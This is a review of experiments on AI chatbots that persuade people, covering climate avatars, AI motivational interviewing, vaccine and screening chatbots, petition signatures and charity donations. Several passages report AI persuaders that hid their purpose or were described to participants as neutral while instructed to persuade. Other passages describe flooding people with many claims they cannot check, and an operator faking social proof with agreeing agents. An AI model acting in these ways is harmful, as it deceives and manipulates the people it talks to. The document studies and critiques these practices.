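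The simulated people even changed their reports of how much single-use plastic they used, by around 20 points on the same kind of scale, although a chat lasting a few minutes cannot alter what someone has already bought. The humans' reports did not change. The researchers interpreted the difference as a bias towards socially desirable answers. A model playing a consumer seems to give the reply that the message was meant to produce, without a real consumer's habits, budget or resistance to change.

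Testing persuasive software on simulated users is cheap and quick, but it can mislead developers about which strategies work. Doudkin and colleagues had used 15,000 simulated interactions to choose their four strategies from a longer list, and dropped appeals to social norms and to scientific information as a result. Since the simulated people turned out to be a poor guide to the real ones, the researchers may have discarded a strategy that would have worked.

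The same team had more success with talking animal characters. *OceanChat* (Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes, 2025) had 900 participants, and its analyses covered between 683 and 782 of them. Some read a scientific text, some read a story told by an animated beluga whale, jellyfish or seahorse, and some heard a story from one of these animals and then talked with it for three rounds. The animal drew on what the person had written and ended each reply with a reflective question.

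Compared with the scientific text, the conversation raised people's intentions to buy refillable products and use less plastic (p < 0.001) and led them to pick more sustainable items in a simulated shopping task (p = 0.031). The story without a conversation had no significant effect on either. The conversation did not change support for climate policies, the sense that climate change is remote, or self-reported plastic use, though the last would not be expected to change if people answered honestly.

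These estimates are less secure because the statistical models adjusted for how likeable, intelligent and lifelike people found the animal, and for how much empathy they felt. People gave those ratings after the conversation, which may have affected their answers. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can remove part of the real effect or create a spurious one, so the estimates are not the simple difference between people who talked to an animal and people who read the text.

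In the chat logs, people dealt with the gap between their values and conduct much as dissonance theory describes. Many apologised to the animal or promised to skip the straw next time. Others said that sustainable products cost too much, or that change had to come from governments and companies. One participant offered a bargain: "I will carpool with my Nissan GTR, but will race more as well." Not all of these are excuses. Someone who can't afford the refillable shampoo has explained the gap, and a good reply would take that seriously.

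### The avatar told to stress consistency

In October 2026 the MIT group published *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a trial in which one agent had explicit instructions to stress consistency between values and actions. The trial randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups had a spoken conversation with an animated figure: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. The researchers told participants beforehand that the likenesses of Thunberg and Watson were AI-generated simulations that neither had endorsed.

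The instructions for the Thunberg figure combined value-action consistency with moral example, collective norms and "reasoned challenge without shaming". All five agents had the same facts about packaging. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in each of four categories (fruit, snacks, soap and shampoo). The table gives the number of extra sustainable choices out of four, compared with the control group and adjusted for participants' starting scores and characteristics.

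| Agent | Main appeal | Straight after the conversation | About two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunberg likeness | Consistency, moral example, norms | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Beluga whale | Testimony from an affected animal | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Watson likeness | Warmth and celebrity | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | Neutral conversation | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | Neutral conversation | 0.00 | −0.05 |

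All four speaking avatars outperformed both the control group and the text chatbot immediately after the conversation. The Thunberg figure had the largest estimated effect, but the four did not differ significantly, and the unnamed woman had no instructions to appeal to consistency. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the consistency appeal caused the change. The appeal could still have contributed modestly, because with about 95 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more.

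Even a clear win for the Thunberg figure would have been hard to interpret, because the figure had a famous face and its instructions combined consistency with several other appeals. An automated analysis of the conversations looked for 40 persuasion techniques, but pointing out a gap between values and actions was not among them, so it is unknown how often the figure did this. The analysis found that the Thunberg figure used more social proof than any other agent.

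Another result from that analysis suggests that getting people to reflect is not enough to change their choices. The text chatbot used reflective language most often, in 84% of the passages examined, with questions such as whether people ever think about packaging, but it had no measurable effect on choices. The avatar of the unnamed woman used such language in 72% of passages and did have an effect. However, the researchers had not checked the automated labels against human judgement, and the two agents also differed in voice, appearance and whether people spoke or typed.

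This trial measured clicks on pictures of products, not purchases. Participants made their choices soon after a conversation about packaging and could easily guess which product the researchers preferred. Even people in the control group, who had no conversation, chose 0.57 more sustainable products the second time. Comparing the results with the control group accounts for that general increase, but a spoken conversation about refills may make the expected answer more obvious than a text chat does.

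Only 287 participants (49.8%) returned about two months later. They were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who dropped out, though return rates were similar across the study groups. Among those who returned, only the whale group still chose significantly more sustainable products than the control group. Some participants had also had a second conversation before the follow-up, so the later figures don't show how long the effects of one conversation last. The whale avatar is promising enough to test again, but it was not significantly better than the other avatars taken together.

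### Why some prompts provoke resistance

These studies differ in topic, format and outcome all at once, so comparing their results can suggest explanations but can't settle them. One explanation has some direct experimental support. In a study of 307 people, Chung, Russell and Hepper (2026) found that online moral criticism made meat-eaters more defensive than criticism of their competence did. They were more sensitive to moral criticism and more inclined to disparage the critic and avoid the matter.

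A consistency prompt can easily be a moral criticism. "You say you care about the climate, but you eat beef twice a week" is an accusation of hypocrisy, however politely a chatbot words it. "Is there anything about how you eat that you'd like to change?" lets the person decide whether there is a conflict. Motivational interviewing, which draws out people's own reasons for change, relies on questions like this. But Chung and colleagues measured defensiveness, not what people ate afterwards, and none of the studies here randomly assigned people to be either asked or told about the same gap between their values and conduct and then observed their behaviour.

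Whether the person holds the value and wants to act on it probably matters too. The overweight adults had a goal that the confrontation could serve, and in the petition experiments the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The British study didn't select meat-eaters by whether they wanted to eat less meat. A list of ways to eat less meat is of little use to people who don't want to, which may be why the action plan did worse than the invitation to reflect. This is a guess, because the published summaries don't separate the participants by how much they wanted to change.

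The avatar trial provides the clearest evidence that people are harder to persuade when they have to give something up. The conversations led people to click on products with less packaging at no extra cost, but they pledged no more of their study bonus to a climate cause than the control group did. They also did not plan to eat less meat or use private transport less. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn therefore advise designers to judge a persuasive agent by the specific decision it is meant to support.

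Designers should record how pressured people feel as well as what they do. In the British study, the reflection prompt had an average effect on willingness close to zero, but people felt measurably more pressured. A company that looked only at willingness would have concluded that the prompt was harmless, and might have sent it to millions of people who would have found it unpleasant and gone on eating as before.

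## Motivational interviews conducted by AI

Motivational interviewing is a method of drawing out people's own reasons for change. The psychologist William Miller described it in 1983 as a way to help problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Counsellors now also use it for smoking, diet and vaccination. It takes a trained person's time, and counsellors differ in how closely they follow it. A language model can hold the same kind of conversation with thousands of people, which also lets researchers test which parts of the method matter.

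### How the interview works

Motivational interviewing is meant for people who are ambivalent, meaning they see reasons both to change and to carry on. More than half of smokers are ambivalent, according to *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025). If the counsellor argues for change, an ambivalent client will often defend the habit, so the counsellor tries to get the client to make the case for change. Counsellors call a client's statements in favour of changing "change talk" and those in favour of carrying on "sustain talk".

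Imagine a man who spends his evenings scrolling through videos. A motivational interviewer asks an open question about his social media habits, listens to the answer, then asks how well those habits fit the life he wants. "Not very," he says. "I'd like to be reading to my son, and half the time I'm on my phone." The interviewer responds with a reflection, which restates what the client has said: "Those evenings with him matter to you." If the interviewer had told him he was neglecting his son, the man would probably have made excuses. With the reflection, he has named both the value and the habit himself, and he can correct the interviewer if the reflection is wrong.

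The interviewer then uses a scaling question, asking him to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is to him to cut down. He says 5, and the interviewer asks, "Why a 5 and not a 0?" To answer, he has to give reasons for cutting down, whereas "Why not a 10?" would have produced reasons for carrying on. The interviewer asks him to rate his confidence and explain that number in the same way, then asks about a habit he has managed to change before. Planning comes last. Ali and colleagues, who wrote their chatbot's instructions with experienced counsellors, told it to wait until the client was voicing less sustain talk, because planning too early can put people off changing.

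Like induced hypocrisy, motivational interviewing draws attention to a gap between what people value and what they do. But the man never preaches to anybody, and the interviewer does not ask him to list his failures. He may also decide there is no gap. A motivational interviewer also praises the client's strengths, which should relieve the discomfort that induced hypocrisy relies on.

### Four conversations about social media

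Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of these ideas with an AI interviewer in *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*. In December 2025 they recruited 2,719 British and American adults, nearly all of them Instagram or TikTok users. On average, participants spent 190 minutes a day on social media and wanted to spend 104. Each had a conversation of about 14 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed one of four randomly assigned protocols.

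In the change-talk conversation, the chatbot followed current practice in motivational interviewing. It asked what was negative about social media, summarised mainly the reasons for cutting down, and steered people back when they began to defend their habits. In the balanced conversation, it also covered the positives, gave them equal weight, and asked people to explain both why their number on the scale was not higher and why it was not lower. The direct-persuasion conversation was designed to break the method's rules. The chatbot opened with research on the harms of heavy use, answered objections with gentle counterarguments, offered two ways of cutting down, and pressed the person to turn one into a firm rule. The control group talked about their daily routines.

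The researchers first checked that the chatbot had held different kinds of conversation. Participants rated the direct persuader as much more inclined to argue, act as an authority and tell them what to do. In a topic analysis, people weighed benefits against drawbacks in 95% of the balanced conversations and 75% of the change-talk ones. The researchers also had a language model grade all 1,369 motivational interviews using the manual that trainers use for human counsellors, and the grades were high and varied little. On 14 training transcripts that experts had already graded, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the experts' scores, which is decent agreement, though the sample is small.

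The table gives the differences from the control group. An asterisk marks those with a p-value above 0.05.

| Outcome | Change talk | Balanced | Direct persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to cut down, straight afterwards (SD) | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Motivation, about two weeks later (SD) | 0.15 | 0.07* | 0.16 |
| Perceived costs of social media (SD) | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Willingness to pay for an app blocker | $0.82 | $0.15* | $0.35* |
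| Predicted daily use (minutes) | −25 | −15 | −39 |
| Self-reported daily use at follow-up (minutes) | −11* | −12 | −24 |

Most of the extra motivation faded within about two weeks. Change talk and direct persuasion kept roughly a third of their initial effect, which is still notable for a single conversation.

The researchers measured willingness to pay by having people choose between a year's access to an app that limits screen time and cash bonuses of increasing size. They honoured the choices of 100 randomly selected participants. The control group valued the app at $3.00 on average, and change talk raised that value by 27%. Exaggerating could cost participants money, so their choices are better evidence of real motivation than a rating scale. However, someone who is keen to cut down may not want an app for it.

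### Why the most motivating conversation did not reduce use the most

Change talk produced the largest estimated rise in motivation, although its lead over direct persuasion could be due to chance (p = 0.10). But people reported cutting down about twice as much after direct persuasion, and that difference was significant. Reactance theory would have predicted the opposite. Direct persuasion irritated and upset people more, but apparently not enough to stop them from acting on it.

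Chopra and colleagues think the plans people made explain the result. Both conversations ended with a plan, but the motivational interviewer asked for small, realistic steps, while the persuader asked for a measurable rule and a way to enforce it. Someone who sets a half-hour limit in their phone's settings can decide once, instead of having to resolve every evening to scroll less.

The follow-up survey only partly supports this explanation. People were 12.6 percentage points more likely to report using a strategy if they had discussed it with the chatbot, compared with 10.3% for strategies they had not discussed. But people probably also bring up strategies they already favour. Direct persuasion raised the use of technical aids, such as built-in time limits, by 7.3 points and change talk raised it by 5.4, but this difference is too small to explain much. The firmer rules remain a plausible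 explanation, though the two conversations also differed in tone and in the information they gave. Adding the strict plan to a change-talk interview would be a better test of whether the rules made the difference.

The balanced conversation raised motivation less than half as much as change talk did, yet people reported cutting down by about the same amount after either one. Chopra and colleagues suggest that people who have considered both sides make more modest plans and find them easier to keep.

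These comparisons depend on people reporting their own use accurately. The researchers paid iPhone users $2 to upload screenshots of their phone's records. Of the 1,194 who had screen-time recording switched on at the start, 444 sent valid screenshots. The correlation between reported and recorded use was 0.53. It could not have been perfect, because the phone's "Social" category included WhatsApp and left out YouTube and Reddit. But this correlation mainly shows that heavy users report more use than light users. People who had promised a chatbot to follow a strict rule might still have under-reported their use by twenty minutes, which would produce the same advantage for direct persuasion. The effects in the screenshots did not differ significantly from those in the reports, but with only about 110 people per type of conversation, that comparison was very imprecise.

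Participants who guessed that the researchers hoped for a reduction did not show significantly larger effects on motivation or beliefs about social media than the others. This check did not cover daily use.

### Vaccination, cancer screening and smoking

The control group in the social media trial talked about something unrelated, so the results do not show whether a chatbot does better than a good leaflet. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children had not, as far as they knew, been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. One group read their government's health material and two groups talked with GPT-4o, all for at least three minutes. The chatbot was instructed to persuade the parents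 and was given each one's main reason for hesitating. It wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to short, chatty replies for the other. A fourth group saw no message.

Immediately afterwards, parents who had talked to a chatbot rated their likelihood of vaccinating 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than parents who had seen no message. The usual-style chatbot did about as well as the health material, and the chatty one did 5.2 points worse. After 15 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect, but the health material still raised intentions by 7.1 points, and after 45 days by 7.4 points. No group reported vaccinating more of their children than the parents who saw no message. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, includes all 1,297 randomised parents and reaches the same conclusions.

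However, the comparison may make the health material look more effective than it would be in practice. Sehgal points out in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that hesitant parents might not choose to spend three minutes on a government web page.

A trial in China had a much better result. It followed 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). Sehgal and colleagues report that parents with two weeks' access to a chatbot were almost four times as likely to get their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment. Those parents could come back with new questions, and LSHTM notes that the chatbot also gave information about costs and where to go. The control group received only the usual health promotion, so part of the advantage may have come from extra information that a leaflet could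 also have supplied.

The vaccine chatbots were not told to conduct motivational interviews, although another language model judged that they largely did. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more directly in a trial with 915 Americans, none of whom reported having been screened for bowel cancer. Some talked to GPT-4.1, which was instructed to use motivational interviewing, while others read a single AI-written message tailored to their age and gender. Both raised intentions to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100 compared with no message, while expert-written material raised them by 7.5 points. Participants spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the AI-written message, with no detectable extra benefit, but the estimates were too imprecise to show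 that the two were equally effective.

This chatbot was not very good at motivational interviewing. An automated analysis found that 65% of its turns contained teaching and only about 1% invited people to take another perspective. A more skilled chatbot might have outperformed the message.

The smoking chatbot that Ali and colleagues built followed motivational interviewing more closely. By an automated count, 98% of its statements were consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a set of high-quality human sessions. A week after a single conversation, 106 smokers rated their confidence that they could quit at 4.5 out of 10 on average, up from 2.8. Their readiness to quit did not change significantly. But the study had no control group, and the researchers had mostly selected people whose confidence was low. Unusually low scores tend to rise on a second measurement even without an intervention,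 so the chatbot may have caused only part of the increase.

Better evidence on smoking and drinking is still to come. *New Doc on the Block*, a 2025 review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, included 15 studies, only three of them randomised trials. In October 2025, UCSF was recruiting 440 participants for *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, a study of a chatbot for smokers. In May 2026, Yonsei University was seeking 220 people for *Clinical Effectiveness of a Motivational Interviewing-Based Conversational Mobile Application for High-Risk Drinkers*, a study comparing four weeks of access to a chatbot app with no app.

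### Blunt and polite feedback

Motivational interviewers avoid giving orders partly because orders provoke reactance. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with a chatbot and 158 people, who imagined they were about to do something unwise, such as ordering fast food despite high blood pressure. One version of the chatbot bluntly told them what they should and should not do, another made a polite suggestion, and a third pretended to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, for instance by calling a new television "a, um, less necessary" purchase.

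| Average rating (1–7) | Blunt | Polite | Pretended slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Politeness caused the least anger and seemed the most persuasive, although some people found it dull. The pretended slip was more surprising and funnier, but it threatened people's sense of freedom about as much as the blunt order did. The questions about this threat included whether the message "tried to manipulate me", so some people may have realised that the slip was deliberate.

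These results seem to conflict with the success of direct persuasion in the social media trial. But the blunt chatbot gave an order in a sentence or two, while the direct persuader offered evidence, asked questions and let people choose between two plans. Cox and colleagues also measured reactions to a hypothetical choice rather than what people went on to do.

### Steering somebody who wants to change

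Chopra and colleagues mostly helped people towards a goal they already had, since 82% of participants used social media more than they wanted to. This justifies persuasion less well for people whose use was already close to their ideal, and direct persuasion reduced their reported use too. People who want to change also haven't necessarily agreed to a one-sided conversation. Suppose the man with the videos says he uses them to keep up with his sister abroad. A balanced interviewer would include this in the summary of his views, while a change-talk interviewer would acknowledge it, move on and leave it out of the summary.

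This selection affected what people concluded. After change talk, participants judged social media to be worse for their lives than the control group did, while after the balanced conversation they judged it to be better. Participants supplied the reasons, but their overall judgement depended partly on which reasons the interviewer had asked for.

People may not notice this kind of steering. The direct persuader and the change-talk interviewer both tried to get participants to cut down, but participants felt much more pressured by the persuader. The interviewer's pressure ratings were only slightly above the control group's. Asking users whether they felt pressured can identify a pushy chatbot, but it could easily miss a selective one.

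Counsellors have long debated whether to steer like this, partly because they disagree about what works. Miller and Rollnick's first textbook, in 1991, made weighing pros and cons central to the method, while current textbooks favour change talk. Chopra and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which a brief motivational interview reduced students' drinking problems, but a version with an added pros-and-cons exercise did not, possibly because the exercise reminded students what they liked about drinking. Two other studies found that such exercises helped.

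The ethical debate is about when a counsellor may favour one answer. In a 2009 article, *Ten Things That Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick denied that the method tricks people into doing what they don't want to do, and argued that it cannot create a motive that isn't already there. This is only partly reassuring, because an ambivalent person has motives on both sides and a skilled interviewer could strengthen either.

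In the 2013 edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick set limits that address this problem. On choices where the counsellor should not prefer an answer, such as whether to donate a kidney, they recommend neutrality and equal attention to both sides. They accept steering when it serves the client's own interests, as it often does with heavy drinking. But they consider steering less appropriate the greater the counsellor's personal stake in the outcome, and they rule it out when a counsellor with such a stake also has power over the client.

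A chatbot has no personal stake, but its operator may have one. Change talk raised the amount participants would pay for an app blocker, but they reported cutting down no more than after the balanced conversation. A company that sells app blockers would therefore profit from change talk, but by Miller and Rollnick's standard it should use the balanced version. A public stop-smoking service has a much better case for steering, because it has nothing to sell and its users have come for help with quitting.

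Consent also depends on what people are told beforehand. In the vaccine trial, the researchers told parents they would talk to a neutral, non-judgemental AI about a complex topic, but the chatbot's instructions were to persuade them to vaccinate. The parents had agreed to take part in a study and knew they were talking to an AI, but "neutral" was a misleading description of its purpose.

An honest interviewer could say at the start that it will focus on reasons for cutting down, and offer to go through both sides instead. This might make it less persuasive, but the social media trial gives some reason to doubt that it would be much less so. The direct persuader in that trial made its aim obvious from its first message, and people reported the biggest reduction after talking to it.

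## Petitions and charity appeals with real signatures and money

The social media trial relied mainly on people's own reports of their screen time. Petitions and charity appeals are a better test of whether a chatbot can get people to act, because a signature or donation leaves a record that doesn't depend on memory or honesty. In the largest experiments, short conversations produced many extra signatures and modest amounts of extra money, nearly always from people who were paid to take part.

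### How the petition experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the first in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. Some people took part in both. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions from established campaign groups. For example, the Electoral Reform Society wanted seats in parliament to match how people vote, and Refugee Action wanted asylum seekers to be allowed to work.

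Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor, then chatted with a language model for about seven minutes. A fifth of them, the control group, talked about a neutral topic such as fluoride or recycling. The others talked to a model instructed to get them to sign.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they wished to sign. Only people who completed the form on a real petition site counted as having signed. The form also required them to accept emails from the organisation, a small burden that probably put off some people who would have ticked a box in a survey.

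The model hid its purpose. The researchers debriefed everyone at the end, but by then the signers' details had gone to a real campaign.

The table shows how much more the persuaded groups did than the control groups.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
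| Share of own bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 points (about 8p) | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | not measured |

The effects were smaller when people had to give up money or effort. Bonuses in the first experiment ranged from 50p to £4, and even people with £2 or £4 to spend gave only 12p more than the control group. Each click in the dull task earned the sponsor 3p, so the extra clicks were worth about 7p per person. That effect came partly from a petition on child poverty and was no longer significant without it.

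Directing charity money cost participants nothing, because they were only choosing who would receive it. The main alternative was GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, so some of the money the sponsors gained would otherwise have gone to another good cause.

The larger effect in the second experiment may not be due to better persuasion strategies. One prompt, which told the model to give information about the issue, was used in both experiments, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2. Two of the four models in the second experiment were newer, and the researchers had replaced two of the petitions with ones on more prominent issues. Either change, or chance, could have contributed to the increase.

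No group discussed the petition with a model that only answered questions, so some of the extra signatures may have come just from spending seven minutes on the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions. The total effect in their own work was still at least as large as the effects of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger, although the earlier studies varied a great deal.

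### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people per strategy and 2,000 in the control group. The examples in the table are invented and involve a chatbot collecting signatures for the petition on voting reform.

| Strategy | What the chatbot might write | Extra signatures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Any mixture of the approaches below, chosen as the conversation develops | 23.7 |
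| If-then plan | "When the petition page opens after this chat, fill in your name before you do anything else." | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | "Should every vote count equally?" Later: "Would you say so in public?" Then: "Will you sign?" | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | "Imagine voting for forty years and never once helping to elect an MP." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | "You sound like someone who acts on their principles." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
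| Anticipated regret | "If nothing has changed by the next election, how will you feel about not having signed?" | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about impact | "With 200 more names from your area, we can ask your MP for a meeting." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | "In 2024 Labour won about a third of the votes and nearly two thirds of the seats." | 16.2 |

In their main text, Hackenburg and colleagues give exact effects for only four of the eight strategies. Going by the overall average, the other four must have added about 19 points on average.

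All eight strategies clearly beat the neutral conversation. The differences among them were larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.002), but small compared with the effect they shared. The weakest strategy still gained more than two thirds as many extra signatures as the strongest. The combined strategy beat if-then plans by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

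The evidence suggests that the models followed their instructions and held different conversations for different strategies. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced each process the strategies were meant to set off, such as imagining regret or making a plan. In general, each strategy scored highest on its own process, and the combined strategy scored fairly high on nearly all of them.

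The features that every version shared may matter most. Each gave a person several minutes of attentive conversation about one cause and ended with one specific thing to do. Many people may never sign petitions because nobody has asked them at a convenient moment. To test this, researchers could add a group in which the model describes the petition in one sentence and politely asks for a signature.

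### Why persuading and mobilising came apart

As noted in the opening section, a chatbot's effect on opinions was practically useless for predicting how many signatures it would collect. The information strategy is the clearest example. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, yet both produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

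Across versions of the chat, how much participants said they had learned was also strongly correlated with how far their opinions moved (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second). It was not significantly correlated with extra signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

The most likely reason is that the two effects happen in different people. Suppose Priya has wanted voting reform for years and rates her support at 7 out of 7, while Tom has never thought about it and gives it a 4. A conversation full of facts moves Tom to a 5. The researchers record a change of opinion, but Tom is still lukewarm and doesn't sign. Priya's rating can't go any higher, and she already knows the facts. She has never got round to signing anything, but she signs when the chatbot asks her to.

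An exploratory analysis supports this account. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had rated their support above 5 at the start with everyone else. Changes in behaviour were concentrated among these supporters, while changes of opinion were concentrated among the others. The researchers checked for a ceiling effect, in which supporters such as Priya have no room left on the scale to show a change of opinion, and concluded that it did not account for the split. Political scientists draw a similar line between persuading people and mobilising those who already agree.

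The lack of correlation may still be partly due to noise. With groups of this size, the estimate for each strategy could be off by nearly four points in either direction, and the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart, so noise could hide a real relationship. It is safer to conclude that a change in opinion is a poor guide to action than that the two are unrelated.

A consistency appeal is meant for people like Priya, who hold a value but haven't acted on it. However, induced hypocrisy was not among the eight strategies. The closest was commitment escalation, which leads people from a shared value to a stated intention and then a pledge. This resembles the first step of induced hypocrisy but omits the second, so the chatbot would not ask Priya about the petitions she had scrolled past.

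The experiment therefore shows that a conversation can persuade people like Priya, but not whether reminding them of their lapses would persuade more of them. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because seven quite different strategies produced results within five points of one another, and an eighth would probably do about the same. If about 40% of people signed, researchers would need roughly 4,000 in each group to reliably detect a three-point advantage over commitment escalation. A campaign has no good reason to make people feel like hypocrites if doing so collects no more signatures than helping them make a plan.

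Mobilising supporters seems less troubling than changing people's minds, since Priya did something she believes in. But politicians treat a large number of signatures as a sign that many people care. If only one side has a chatbot that turns passive supporters into signers, the count will partly reflect who had the chatbot.

### From simulated donors to professional fundraisers

Charity appeals have been a standard test for persuasive software since 2019, when Wang and colleagues published a task called Persuasion for Good. One party tries to persuade another to donate part of a $2 payment to the children's charity Save the Children. Researchers still use the task, sometimes without any human participants. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, had language models play the donors. In most versions of their test, more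 than nine in ten simulated donors gave something, and the average gift ranged from 63 to 76 cents. Simulated people changed their minds much more easily than real ones in the climate experiments, so such figures are useful mainly for comparing one piece of software with another.

In each of two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), about 650 Americans read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest, and participants did not know which were which. They could keep a real 10-cent bonus or divide it among themselves and the charities.

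The AI's posts did slightly better in both experiments, though the average difference was less than a third of a cent in each. In the first, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, AI posts received 14.2% of the bonus on average and human posts 12.7%. In the second, where the writers were ordinary Americans who could win $10 for the most effective appeals, the averages were 13.3% for AI posts and 10.5% for human posts.

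Because all six posts competed for the same 10 cents, the experiments can show only how people divided their gifts, not whether AI appeals increase giving overall. None of the writers was a professional fundraiser.

Each post was also either generic, tailored to the reader (by age, sex, politics and religiosity), or deliberately tailored to somebody quite different. Correctly tailored posts raised more in donations than generic ones only in the second experiment. Mismatched posts never did better than generic ones, and readers found them less persuasive when the AI had written them. A charity that guesses wrongly about its supporters could therefore do worse than one that sends everyone the same message.

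For a tougher comparison, many of the researchers behind the petition experiments recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

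The experiment gave each of its 2,888 participants a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated, while those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more than the control group. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and Claude's donors also gave larger amounts.

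That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio compares increases over the control group, so the total sums raised may differ by less. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. In the direct comparison, which is more reliable, the AI's effect was 14.7p larger than the canvassers' (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

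The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar format. They had to type, without using their voices or faces, and could not paste in prepared text or start writing before the other person had replied. The researchers needed some of these rules to stop people from passing off AI text as their own. But the canvassers' firm raised about £36 per donor in its real campaigns, and a typed chat over a £1 bonus may not bring out the skills behind that. The result is good evidence that AI beats professionals in written conversation, but only weak evidence about how it would compare with them in person.

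Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion processes in the survey. The largest gap was for making a plan, even though the AI's instructions were about the impact of donations. The researchers suspect that people who feel convinced give high ratings to everything, which is also a reason to be cautious about the similar ratings in the petition experiment.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. A lasting effect matters more to a charity that wants monthly donors than to one making a single appeal.

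### Whether speed and volume explain the advantage

The same project had already compared how well AI and other human persuaders changed political opinions. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points after the coaching.

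A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. So the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions until its messages were about as long as a debater's. With these changes, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

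The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 combinations of persuader and study, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Participants also thought the restricted AI argued less well and taught them less. These ratings fell further than their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the chat.

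This is strong evidence that speed and volume together made the AI more persuasive than people, at least on opinions. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't explain why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without judging each claim.

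The last possibility fits badly with the idea that persuasion means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply. Participants were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

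It is less clear that volume explains the donations, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports no fundraising test with a slowed-down AI. The petition results are a reason for doubt, since facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures. But in the fundraising test Claude gave facts about what a donation would do, which may be more useful to someone deciding whether to give 50p. A further experiment could slow down the fundraising AI and measure whether the canvassers then raise as much.

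### Agreement that a program has arranged

All of these chatbots worked alone. An operator can also fill a chat with several agents that agree with one another, which creates social proof where there was none.

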